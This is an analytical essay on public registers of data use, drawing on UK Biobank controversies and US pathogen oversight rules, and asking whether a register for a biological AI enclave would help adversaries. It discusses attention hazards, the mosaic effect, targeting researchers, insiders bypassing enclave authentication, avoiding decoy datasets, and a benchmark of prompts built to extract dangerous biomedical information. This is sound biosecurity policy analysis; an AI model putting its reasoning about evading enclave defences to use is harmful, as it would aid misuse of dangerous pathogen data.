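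In all three disputes, outsiders relied mainly on who the applicant was. They also needed the purpose to judge the insurers' projects, but they hardly used the scientific details. That pattern is mildly encouraging for a biological AI enclave, where the scientific topic is the most worrying part of an entry. But an enclave's register would lose most of its value for this kind of scrutiny if it left out the institutions.

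### When somebody broke the rules

Registers have been much less useful against people who never appeared on them. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported, based on undercover filming, that members of a group promoting "race science" had claimed to have UK Biobank data. The register had no visible part in exposing the claim.

UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named and had blocked the group's attempts to get access. Its analysts thought the group was probably using summary statistics that anyone can download, partly because the transcript mentioned a type of file that UK Biobank does not use. A search of the internet and dark web found no sign of the data. UK Biobank complained that the newspaper would not share the full footage, so its analysts had seen only part of the transcript.

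medConfidential still maintains that UK Biobank gave data to a project run by eugenicists, through a company in Wyoming, a US state that does not publish who owns its companies. The register could not settle this disagreement. It does not list refusals, which would have supported UK Biobank's account, and it cannot reveal who stands behind a company.

The register may also have been out of date when the story broke. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank listed no new projects from July 2024 until mid-2025, although it continued to approve them. UK Biobank does not appear to have answered this claim publicly. If the claim is correct, anyone who searched the register then for a suspicious recent approval would have found nothing, even if one existed.

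#### Data in public code repositories

In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had exposed de-identified UK Biobank data online dozens of times. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

The oversight committee says this usually happens when researchers post their analysis code on GitHub and some of the underlying data goes with it. The evidence was therefore in the code repositories, and the projects' register entries would have looked normal.

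Collins told participants that UK Biobank had no evidence, after 14 years of sharing data, that anyone had been identified against their will. UK Biobank later suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had not taken enough care. When UK Biobank cannot get a researcher to remove data from a website, it sends the website a legal notice. medConfidential concludes from these notices that UK Biobank does not know who its users are. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since some researchers may have ignored UK Biobank's messages.

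#### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants.

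The staff traced the data by comparing them with internal records of what each project had received. Two of the listings led to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. Both lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. In the third listing, a screenshot matched one hospital's project, but the dataset that UK Biobank later obtained had gone to a different one.

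Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings and closed its research platform to everyone. The committee warns that its own account depends heavily on what the institutions said, which UK Biobank could not independently verify.

A public register would not have revealed the two account-sharers, because each used a legitimate project as cover. UK Biobank's own monitoring also missed the listings, and the independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have found out about them without the emailed tip. After the tip, its private records of who had received which data were very useful. An enclave could keep similar records without publishing them.

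The committee also acknowledges that some researchers use UK Biobank data for a purpose other than the one they described, and that about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their agreements ended. A register lists what the data holder approved, so these projects would look like any others on it.

Readers can fill part of this gap by comparing a team's published papers with what it proposed. medConfidential similarly cited a September 2025 paper to argue that researchers were still using general practice records that it believes UK Biobank obtained without a legal basis. But this method works only after publication, and someone who plans to sell data or misuse a pathogen model is unlikely to write a paper about it.

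### Missing, late and vague entries

The scrutiny that registers allow depends on data holders keeping them properly. The Alliance's 2021 review of 53 organisations found that many data holders had no register. Those that did usually published titles, summaries and the names of applicants and organisations. They were far less likely to say how sensitive the data were or where researchers analysed them, and most did not say how often they updated the register.

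The shared Gateway register was meant to help, but by April 2022 it contained entries from only 13 data holders (Karrar, 2022, *How can we support adoption of the data use register standard?*). HDR UK planned to start collecting information on data uses that month and report it to the Alliance's board every quarter. The more recent figure of 800 entries shows that the register has useful content, but we can't tell from it what proportion of approved projects the register includes.

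Some entries appear long after the work has begun. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service, which supports research using health data, added its COVID-19 projects to the Gateway register in 2021/22 and its older projects a year later. Late entries still help historians and auditors, but they are much less useful to a patient who wants to object before a company receives the data.

An entry can also be published promptly but omit what readers most want to know. The title of one UK Biobank project, approved on 30 June 2023, mentions training "health- and bio-informaticians in UK and abroad" without naming the other countries. medConfidential complains that UK Biobank's entries do not show which data a project received or whether the researchers could download them. Those details would have shown how much there was to worry about in the case of the company in California.

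Filling registers directly from application forms, as the Alliance wants, would not solve this problem if the forms don't require the information. medConfidential says that the public version of UK Biobank's form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, while applications for NHS England data can be tens of pages long. UK Biobank also carries out background checks, but a register filled only from a one-page form will contain little information.

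Readers also need to know whether a data holder has changed the register. The campaign group medConfidential says one project page disappeared when UK Biobank launched its new website in 2025 and quietly returned weeks later. It also says UK Biobank blocked web archiving services from saving the pages, so the group now keeps its own archive.

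## How could a register entry about pathogen research help someone do harm?

Campaigners copied UK Biobank's project list into a spreadsheet to look for unsuitable users. Someone could search the register of a biological AI enclave in the same way for dangerous topics or the people who work on them. How much this helped them would depend on what the entries contained and how much of it was available elsewhere.

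### An invented entry, field by field

This entry uses placeholders for the pathogen and for the property under study. It otherwise resembles the fuller version of the UK health sector's format.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Predicting Property Y in new variants of Agent X |
| Agent | Agent X |
| Capability studied | Property Y |
| Dataset | Dataset D, laboratory measurements, BDL-4 |
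| People | Dr A (lead), Dr B, Dr C |
| Institution | University U, with Company V |
| Dates | Approved 3 March; access for two years |
| Outputs | One paper; one trained model, kept in the enclave |
| Code | Links to the training script and the job log |

RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* bases its risk questions on who, what, where, when, why and how. An entry like this one answers most of them, and the code partly answers "how".

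The title shows a reader that specialists connect Agent X with Property Y. Each may already appear on a published list of concerns, but the pairing may be new to the reader. The word "predicting" also implies that the team expects a model to work, while "improving the prediction of" would imply that one already does.

The agent's name reveals little if Agent X is a notorious virus, but if it is an obscure one, the BDL-4 label beside the dataset makes the name more informative. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve BDL-4 for viral families likely to cause pandemics in humans, and for data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. The label therefore reveals an expert judgement about Agent X that the reader might not have been able to make.

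The capability field may add almost nothing to what is already public, because the paper that proposed the data levels names the broad properties of concern, such as transmissibility and virulence. An entry that named a narrow mechanism few people outside the specialty have considered would reveal more.

A thief learns from the dataset field that the measurements exist and where to find them. A complete list of datasets could also weaken one of the enclave's defences. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest exposing intruders by planting decoys, fake datasets that legitimate users would have little reason to open. An intruder who had read a full public list of the real datasets could avoid the decoys. The operator could list the decoys as well, but then the register would contain false entries.

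The names show who can log in. This creates what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes someone a target. Named researchers may also face harassment. The institution field identifies the laboratory that made the measurements, which may also hold samples of Agent X. Competitors can learn something about the company's plans from seeing its name in the entry, but that harm is commercial and has little to do with security.

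The dates in an entry show when the project's accounts are active. They may also indicate how the work is going. A renewal suggests that the first two years went well, while an early end suggests that the team gave up or ran out of money.

The outputs field confirms that training produced something. The paper is already public, but the entry may be the only public sign that the model exists. Discussing a related problem with software that screens DNA orders, Millett (2024) warns in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* that demonstrating a biological threat in practice may compound the hazard of describing it in theory. A finished model is a milder demonstration, because it shows that the prediction can be done.

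### Drawing attention and signalling feasibility

Some invented numbers illustrate Bostrom's argument that a pointer helps an adversary by shortening the search. Suppose an adversary could pursue 200 lines of work, of which 5 would succeed, and tries them in random order. On average, the first success comes at attempt (200 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1), or roughly the 33rd. Now suppose a register lists 20 of the 200, including 4 of the 5 that would succeed. An adversary who sticks to the list succeeds on average at attempt (20 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1), or roughly the 4th. Although the list contains no methods, it helps the adversary by excluding most of the lines of work that would fail.

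The calculation assumes that the adversary is already looking and can carry out each attempt. The most famous attention hazard in biology shows how much the result depends on both assumptions.

In Kabul in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers that had belonged to al-Qaeda. The desktop machine, used mostly by Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, contained a message of 15 April 1999 from him to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reproduces part of it from Cullison. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. The two men started a biological weapons programme the following month.

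The West Point article suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little anthrax an attack on Washington would need. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) also says, in half a sentence citing a 2002 *New Yorker* article, that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme.

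The memo is good evidence of motive, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him, but there were probably other causes. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, attributed al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The group had also set up a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. American warnings may have directed an existing ambition towards biology.

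RAND's framework makes a stronger claim about the same episode. It dates the programme to 2001 and describes al-Zawahiri as replicating methods from articles in scientific journals. In the 1999 message, however, he was only passing on references he had found in a book, hoping Atif could get somebody to obtain them. The message is much better evidence that warnings attract attention than that journals supplied the methods.

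The memo is an imperfect guide to registers, because the warnings that al-Zawahiri noticed were prominent, official and about a whole class of weapons. A register entry is one line about a much narrower subject, in a list that few people read. Such a line seems unlikely to give anyone the idea of biological terrorism. It could more plausibly help someone who already has the idea choose where to start.

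Al-Qaeda also gained very little from turning its attention to biological weapons. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain. Shortening the search for options does not help someone who cannot carry out any of them.

An approval can show an adversary where to look. It can also signal that experts think something is feasible, which gives the adversary a reason to continue after early failures. Lewis and colleagues describe a precedent from the years before the Second World War in which nobody disclosed a technique. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful, and began developing its own.

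In an enclave, the signal would be a committee's decision to grant access to restricted data and expensive computing time. One approval is weak evidence that a project will succeed, because a committee mainly judges whether the project is safe and in the public interest, and plenty of approved research fails. A renewal is stronger evidence. Several laboratories independently working on Property Y would be stronger still, but a reader could learn that only by comparing entries.

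### Finding people and laboratories to target

A register could also help people find data to steal or scientists to recruit. Recent criminal cases show that attackers target biological researchers by topic, although the researchers in the cases below were already well known for their work, and none of the cases involves a register.

In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, to the United States to face hacking charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu told a Chinese intelligence officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer allegedly directed him to the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. A court has not yet decided whether these allegations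 are true.

The hackers allegedly got into the network before they picked out individuals, so a list of names would have been useful once they were inside. The department does not explain how the officer chose the mailboxes, but a university's staff pages might have been enough.

An earlier indictment similarly alleged that two Chinese hackers had looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies "publicly known" for work on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests (Fortune, 2020). A register would not have helped the hackers, because companies working on COVID-19 in 2020 were announcing it to investors and the press. But a team studying an obscure pathogen gets no such publicity, and the enclave's register might be the only place that lists its members together.

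The Justice Department also describes Chinese contractors as largely indiscriminate hackers who search widely for vulnerable computers and then try to sell whatever they find. A register is of limited use to hackers who work that way, but it would be more useful to an intelligence service that wants a specific dataset.

Recruitment was central to al-Qaeda's plans. In the same 1999 message, al-Zawahiri told Atif that finding a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, and a June message included a call to look for qualified people in educational institutions. The group hired a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who visited a high-containment laboratory in Europe but did not get the strain or vaccines he wanted. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Rauf's successor, Yazid Sufaat, later approached a scientist at an Indonesian institute, who refused to help.

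The West Point article concludes that, throughout its programme, al-Qaeda tried and failed to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes. A register would have given al-Qaeda more names to approach. But it found scientists without one, and its recruits either failed or refused. A longer list might have led only to more refusals, though it would also have improved the chance of finding someone who agreed.

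A recruited microbiologist has to smuggle a sample out of a building, but a recruited scientist with authorised access to an enclave could query a dangerous model remotely. Bloomfield and colleagues propose defences that would make a stolen password nearly useless at the highest levels, including hardware keys, facial recognition and software that recognises each person's typing. These defences don't stop an authorised user who is cooperating with an attacker, because they only check that the right person is at the keyboard. Monitoring for unusual behaviour or the checks on what leaves the enclave might catch that user.

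### The mosaic effect

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that look harmless reveal something sensitive when combined. A register is unusually prone to this because every entry has the same fields and the operator keeps adding entries.

Suppose the enclave's staff worry about naming Agent X and call it "a respiratory virus" in every entry. In the first year, Dr A's project appears with that description and a link to Dataset D. In the second year, Dr B's separate project on Dataset D produces a paper whose title names Agent X. Although the staff made no mistake in any single entry, a reader who follows the link from the dataset can now fill in the missing name in Dr A's entry and in that of every other project that used the same data.

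Trends across entries can also be revealing. Suppose one project mentions Property Y in the first year and six do in the third. Three of the laboratories have renewed their access, and the two that used a different approach have let theirs lapse. Each fact reveals little alone, but together they suggest that research on Property Y is fruitful and that one approach works better than the other.

Replacing a single title with a reference number may not hide the project's subject, because someone who knows which scientists work at the institution may be able to guess it.

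Lewis and colleagues discuss scientific findings in general and do not mention registers. They argue that many biological threats require several pieces of information, and that any one piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown. They consider the pieces that are hardest to discover the most hazardous. They add that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom write down, and a register would not contain it.

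If, as they argue, a piece becomes more dangerous as other pieces appear, then an entry that was safe in the first year may be unsafe in the third, even if its text hasn't changed. Withdrawing it would achieve little, since readers may have kept copies, as medConfidential does with UK Biobank's pages. Under RAND's framework, research teams should assess their information hazards before a project starts, again within eight weeks of the start, and once more at the end. A team would catch changes within its own project this way, but it wouldn't know what other researchers were about to publish.

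The problem is harder when there are several operators. Millett discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which one member of a community can bring about an outcome that the rest do not want. If three enclaves hold copies of Dataset D and two describe it vaguely, the third can reveal what they withheld by publishing one detailed entry.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. An attacker has to recognise which of many possible combinations are meaningful, and some of the inferences will be wrong. For example, a laboratory may have let its access lapse only because a postdoctoral researcher moved to another city.

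### Why code and job logs are more dangerous here

OpenSAFELY's researchers write their code on dummy data, so a stranger who copies the code for a statin study gets only instructions for counting people who take statins.

In a biological AI enclave, the code itself could be sensitive. A script that trains a model to rank variants of Agent X by Property Y has to define Property Y in terms a computer can apply. It also records the measurements the team used, its method of preparing them and its standard for a good prediction. Those decisions may represent months of expert work and are part of the capability the enclave is meant to protect.

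Someone who read the script would still lack the data and the trained weights, which would stay inside the enclave. This is a substantial protection against most people, but a weaker one against someone who has their own measurements, or where older public data would work nearly as well.

Prompts and queries can be hazardous for a different reason: someone who reads a researcher's precise question learns what is worth asking. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models respond to attempts to extract dangerous biomedical information, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and the most serious responses out of unrestricted public repositories. People who need them for auditing or safety research may apply by stating their purpose, affiliation and plan for handling the material, and may be given only the part they need. The benchmark's prompts are designed to elicit harmful answers, so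 they are likely to be more hazardous than a typical researcher's queries. But the same reasoning would apply to some of the queries in an enclave whose models can answer them.

A job log would show the order in which a team tried things, which neither the code nor the finished paper contains. Suppose a log similar to OpenSAFELY's showed that Dr A's team ran one version of its model three times in April and never returned to it. The team then ran another version 200 times between May and August, using increasing computing time, and in September asked to release some results. Without seeing any code, a reader could guess which version had worked.

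Scientists rarely publish their failed approaches, so a log could save an adversary from repeating them. A detailed log of repeated and abandoned attempts might provide a crude form of the optimisation advice that the enclave's output checks are meant to block. Bloomfield and colleagues do not discuss whether an enclave for pathogen data should make its job log public.

A delay like the one OpenSAFELY allows for code may not solve the problem. In software security, it is similarly customary to give a vendor time to fix a flaw before announcing it. The US cybersecurity agency may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor. Millett argues that such deadlines may be inappropriate for biological vulnerabilities, because some of them cannot be patched. A log of how to predict Property Y might be as useful to an attacker after a year as on the first day, or even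 more useful, since Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous when the techniques needed to exploit it get cheaper.

### How much would a register add to what is already public?

One objection is that scientists already publicize their work. Funders publish the titles and summaries of grants, and researchers post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), speak at conferences and list their projects on laboratory websites. A virologist who applies to an enclave has probably presented some of the underlying measurements already. In that case, anyone could find most of the hypothetical entry online, and an enclave that withheld it would give up public scrutiny for almost no gain in security.

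This is a strong objection because only the added risk can justify withholding an entry. Lewis and colleagues use a similar standard, arguing that for information to be high risk, it should provide a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. In the earlier example, suppose that an adversary who reads grant summaries and papers can narrow the 200 lines of work to 30, including 4 that would succeed. The first success then comes on average at about the 6th attempt. The register brings that down to about the 4th, saving 2 attempts, compared with 29 for someone who had read nothing else.

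The objection is most convincing for a publicly funded project on a well-known pathogen whose team has already posted a preprint. It is also convincing when the adversary is a government with its own virologists. Lewis and colleagues argue that sophisticated actors probably already know the easily discovered hazards or could rediscover them. But they think publicising even an easy insight can be risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have reached it on their own.

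AI may be changing which of these groups matters more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that large language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level. The tasks were done on a computer, so the result does not show that the same people could succeed in a laboratory. But if a chatbot can explain what Property Y is and find the relevant literature, knowing what to ask about becomes a larger part of the remaining difficulty, and a register would provide that information.

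Even if every fact in an enclave's register were already public, the register would create an attention hazard by singling out certain projects. The scientific literature mixes a few hazardous projects with a vast number of harmless ones and does not label them, whereas a register for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would list only projects that use data experts consider dangerous. An operator could reduce this hazard by running harmless projects in the same enclave and leaving hazard levels out of the register.

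If an enclave admits a privately funded team, a full register entry could reveal the project for the first time, because the team may have no public grant summary and no plans to publish a paper. Bloomfield and colleagues note that significant pathogen research and biological model development happen outside government-supported institutions, and they want their rules to cover this work.

Early work is another exception. Under the UK health sector's standard, entries should appear in near real time, so an entry would be public soon after approval, possibly years before any paper. Until then, the register could be the only public source showing which dataset the team chose or which narrow mechanism it is studying. The added risk should fall as the team publishes, but not for projects that end without a paper or for failed attempts recorded in a job log.

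Some fields in a register entry would add new information even about a famous project. A paper lists its authors, but it does not show which of them currently have an account on the enclave or when their access ends.

Nobody can reliably estimate how much a register entry would help someone do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the thin evidence on biological risks from AI to two problems: relevant data are often classified, and researchers who test whether AI helps people develop weapons may break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers often measure performance on harmless substitute tasks instead. A similar test would suit registers. Researchers could invent a register about a harmless subject, give it to one group and ordinary internet access to another, and see which group identified the most promising projects sooner. The difference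 would be a rough measure of what the register adds.

Without such a measurement, Lewis and colleagues would lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. They also warn that excessive secrecy leaves well-meaning people more likely to cause harm by accident and less able to respond to an attack. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes its main finding as a potential attention hazard, but argues for publishing it because concealment would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to manage it. That argument is persuasive for a finding about widely used AI models, but weaker for the title of one project on Agent X, which would give hardly anyone a warning they could act on.

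An operator would have to decide what its entries should disclose before publishing the first one. Lewis and colleagues caution that trying to keep something secret late can be counterproductive, because a public argument over whether to release it also draws attention to it. If an enclave ran a full register for two years and then began deleting titles, anyone with a saved copy could see which projects to look up.

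## What must dangerous pathogen research disclose, and what is withheld?

Governments have for decades supervised laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and some of their rules require disclosure while others forbid it. In the United States, the list of the most tightly regulated pathogens is public, but federal agencies may not reveal which laboratory holds which. But a university that receives NIH money for genetic engineering has to post minutes in which its biosafety committee names the scientist and the organism, and the same project can fall under both rules.

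### Select agents

American laboratories must register with the government before they possess, use or transfer a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. The list of agents is public. Edwin's *Balancing Security and Transparency for BSAT Research* reproduces the legal requirement that the health secretary review and republish it at least every two years. In Bostrom's terms the list is an attention hazard, since it shows readers which organisms the government fears most. But officials could hardly require laboratories to register agents without naming them.

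The record of who holds these agents is secret. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 262a* requires a national database of registered people, their locations and the agents they possess, use or transfer. According to the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page, the agricultural part of a 2002 bioterrorism law bars federal agencies answering freedom of information requests from releasing registration or transfer documents, or anything derived from them that identifies which agent a specific person has.

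The public health part of the law has a matching rule, section 262a(h). It also covers the database, any other compilation that reveals who holds which agents, and notices that an agent has escaped or gone missing. Congress seems to have worried about the mosaic effect. One laboratory's work on anthrax may be common knowledge, but a complete directory of such laboratories would make it much easier for a thief to find a target.

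The public gets totals instead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the select agent programme's annual report gives the number of restricted experiments it reviewed and how many it approved or denied. APHIS, the agricultural inspection service that helps run the programme, says the report also covers inspection findings, transfers, thefts, losses and releases. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) also reported denying 18 people access in 2024.

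These totals include refusals, unlike any of the British health data registers. A reader can see whether losses are rising and whether reviewers ever refuse anyone. But someone who lives near a high-containment laboratory cannot find out whether it lost anything. APHIS says that none of the year's incidents posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture, but outsiders cannot verify this.

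Britain presumes disclosure of work with genetically modified organisms, whereas American law withholds the holder's identity in every case. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, keeps a public register of the contained laboratory work that institutions must report to it. Entries identify the institution and describe the organism and the purpose in general terms. Officials need a reason to withhold an entry, and the rules allow them to leave out details on grounds of national security.

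Neither arrangement fits a biological AI enclave well. Hiding the holder's identity makes sense for a freezer of samples, because a thief has to know which building to enter. An enclave's data sit behind a log-in, so a thief would look for an account holder. An operator that copied the select agent rules would publish its list of restricted viruses and hide its users. Yet outsiders in the disputes over UK Biobank used the applicant's identity more than any other information. An operator that followed the British approach could name institutions, but officials might invoke the security exemption for every entry if the enclave held only the most hazardous data.

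### The infection at Texas A&M

The American secrecy rule restricts federal agencies, but it does not stop a laboratory from talking about its own work or override a state's public records law. In 2007 this gap let a small watchdog group expose a serious breach.

A group called the Sunshine Project used Texas law to request accident records from Texas A&M University. The documents showed that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006 and that the university had not told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although federal rules required it to. It then emerged that the university had also failed to report blood tests showing that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

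The brucellosis case is a clearer example of outsiders using official records to expose a broken rule than any of the UK Biobank controversies. But a register of approved projects would not have helped, because the brucellosis project was registered and its entry would have looked normal, as entries did at UK Biobank. The outsiders relied on records of an accident, which existed because somebody at the university had written them down.

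The group also needed a legal right to see the records, which it had because Texas A&M is a public university in a state with a records law. A company running an enclave, or a private university hosting one, would usually have no duty to release its records. A federal agency could refuse a request if the enclave's files revealed who held which agent, under the rule that protects select agent registrations. An operator could give outsiders similar access by promising to publish incidents, even if it publishes little about projects.

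### Secret reviewers for pandemic pathogens

A longer dispute concerned the people who approve the most dangerous experiments. In 2012 two research teams published studies in which they modified the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for humans in research on respiratory disease. According to GAO, supporters consider the studies significant because they identified mutations that might let the virus evolve the same ability in nature. Critics worried that a modified virus could escape or that someone could copy the work.

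In 2014 the US government paused funding for research likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause in 2017 with a review system. A group inside the department would weigh the risks and benefits of any proposal expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before the department decided whether to fund it. The term roughly means a virus that could already cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful.

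In February 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the group had cleared two H5N1 projects, which HHS had not publicly announced. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, protested in the *Washington Post* later that month. They doubted that anyone should do such experiments at all. They also objected that HHS had not disclosed its reasoning or who the reviewers were, so outsiders could not judge how rigorous the review had been.

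HHS said it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of a competition for grants. That is a reasonable ground for redacting parts of a document, but it does not explain why the department did not disclose the approvals themselves or who sat on the panel. It also has nothing to do with information hazards. The methods of the original ferret experiments had been in print since 2012, and the two laboratories were famous for them, so an attacker would have learned very little from an announcement.

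Disclosure has slowly improved since then. By July 2025, the website of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinates these reviews, described four projects that NIH had referred since 2018. Researchers changed or removed parts of three projects to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but concluded that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same question.

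This shows that the panel sometimes requires changes, which a list of approvals would not reveal. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS also disclose the composition and expertise of those involved in the reviews, and how they apply their criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

GAO asked for disclosure of the panel's composition and expertise, which would reveal less than members' names. Readers could have checked whether the panel included, for example, a specialist in laboratory accidents, without learning the identity of anyone they could harass or bribe. But they could not have checked for conflicts of interest. A biological AI enclave will also have to choose whether to name the members of its access committee or describe only its composition and expertise. That choice is largely separate from whether to publish projects, because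 a committee member's name reveals nothing about what any particular scientist is doing.

### Biosafety committees must post their minutes

While HHS was keeping its pandemic pathogen reviewers anonymous, NIH made local biosafety review more open. Each American institution that receives NIH funding for genetic engineering has an institutional biosafety committee that reviews this work. These committees date from 1976, and there are now thousands of them. Institutions already had to give their committees' minutes to anyone who asked. On 28 March 2025, NIH (2025) announced that, for every meeting from 1 June onwards, institutions would have to post the minutes on a public website as soon as they had approved them and made any permitted redactions.

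NIH also began publishing the committees' rosters, which list each member's name and role, along with contact details for the chair and the biological safety officer. This ended local reviewers' anonymity, years after Inglesby and Lipsitch had complained that national reviewers were anonymous.

#### What the minutes contain

NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) suggested a format, which institutions could ignore if they covered the same information. In August 2026 NIH published a draft version that would be compulsory. The new template, by NIH (2026), asks for these details about each project:

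- the lead scientist's name and a registration number or title
- the organism, including notable features such as how harmful it is or which antibiotics work against it
- the source of any genetic material and the changes the team will make
- the types of experiment, for example in cell cultures or animals
- the risks, the precautions and the containment level
- the committee's vote, with any conditions

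The minutes could contain more biological detail than the invented enclave entry for Agent X, because they could also describe how the scientists intend to modify the organism.

Institutions may redact trade secrets, other confidential commercial information, and "specific information where disclosure would directly compromise institutional or national security". The 2026 draft adds committee members' home addresses and telephone numbers to this list. It also says institutions should write down their redaction criteria, which the 2025 version only recommended as helpful. The minutes can omit exact laboratory addresses but must give the general location. The 2025 template explained that this lets local communities understand what research is happening nearby.

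Both versions also list information that institutions may not redact, including the names of committee members and lead scientists and anything widely available elsewhere. NIH's examples of widely available information include grant numbers and the organisms a scientist uses, "including Select Agents". So a university may have to post a fact that the CDC would have to withhold if someone requested the registration file. The two rules are consistent if the danger comes from the government's complete directory rather than from a single laboratory's well-known research.

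NIH's test of what is already public resembles the standard Lewis and colleagues proposed, which is based on how much a disclosure adds to what people can already find. The test works well for a scientist who has published for years on the same bacterium. It gives less guidance on a new project that combines a known organism with an unpublished idea. The institution would then have to argue that the details directly compromise security, though NIH says most institutions should not need to put such information in their minutes.

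Two smaller changes in the draft would close gaps already seen with health data. Committees would have to record approvals they delegated to someone outside the meeting, the kind of decision Phil Booth had complained about in England. Institutions would also have to host the minutes on their own websites, even if they pay an outside company to run the committee.

The template also has a section for accidents. If Texas A&M had followed such a rule in 2006, the infection should have appeared in its minutes without a records request. But the university hid the infection from the CDC, so it might also have hidden it from its committee.

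#### One set of minutes

Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) cover a video meeting on 15 July 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect. The committee approved 14 projects, 13 of them on condition that the scientists corrected their paperwork. Some corrections are about safety, such as explaining what could happen to someone exposed to a protein that enters cells. Many are clerical, such as adding the date the emergency eyewash was last flushed, which the committee requests repeatedly.

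The most hazardous of the 14 projects was the only one that required biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Its title is "2025 Biosafety Renewal", and the minutes do not identify the organism. They mention mouse cells and a spleen sample, and record a request for the latest version of the laboratory's safety procedure. For another project, on how hosts respond to pathogens that live inside cells, the committee asked the scientist to specify the genus, species and strain, but the minutes do not include the answer.

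No scientist's name appears beside any project, although NIH's guidance at the time already prohibited removing names. Several titles begin with a colon or dash, as if a name had once come first. The names might have been redacted, never printed by the form, or lost when staff posted the file.

An institution can publish eight pages of minutes and leave out the two facts that would most interest a worried neighbour or an attacker, as this university did. This was one meeting at one university, so it is not evidence of what thousands of other committees do. Whoever filled in the form probably did not make the title vague on purpose. If an enclave let applicants write their own titles, some would be just as vague, and readers could not tell whether the vagueness was careless or deliberate.

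The minutes also mix hazardous work with other research, whereas an enclave's register of BDL-3 and BDL-4 projects would list it separately. At Michigan State, the containment project appears among studies of plant proteins, addictive drugs and hydrogels. Each institution posts its own files, so a reader who wants a national picture has to collect them from many websites. These obstacles reduce the attention hazard, although less than they did when NIH's committees began, because software can now find and read thousands of documents.

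### What officials tell each other

In February 2026, after two years of work, GAO published its review of how four HHS agencies assess the risks of pathogen research. It found that the agencies' procedures generally matched federal biosafety guidance, but criticized the agencies for not telling the public the results of those procedures.

In December 2024 the agencies reported to the president's homeland security adviser on projects they supported that counted as dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The report, which had no public equivalent, described the risks that reviewers had identified and the precautions in place or proposed.

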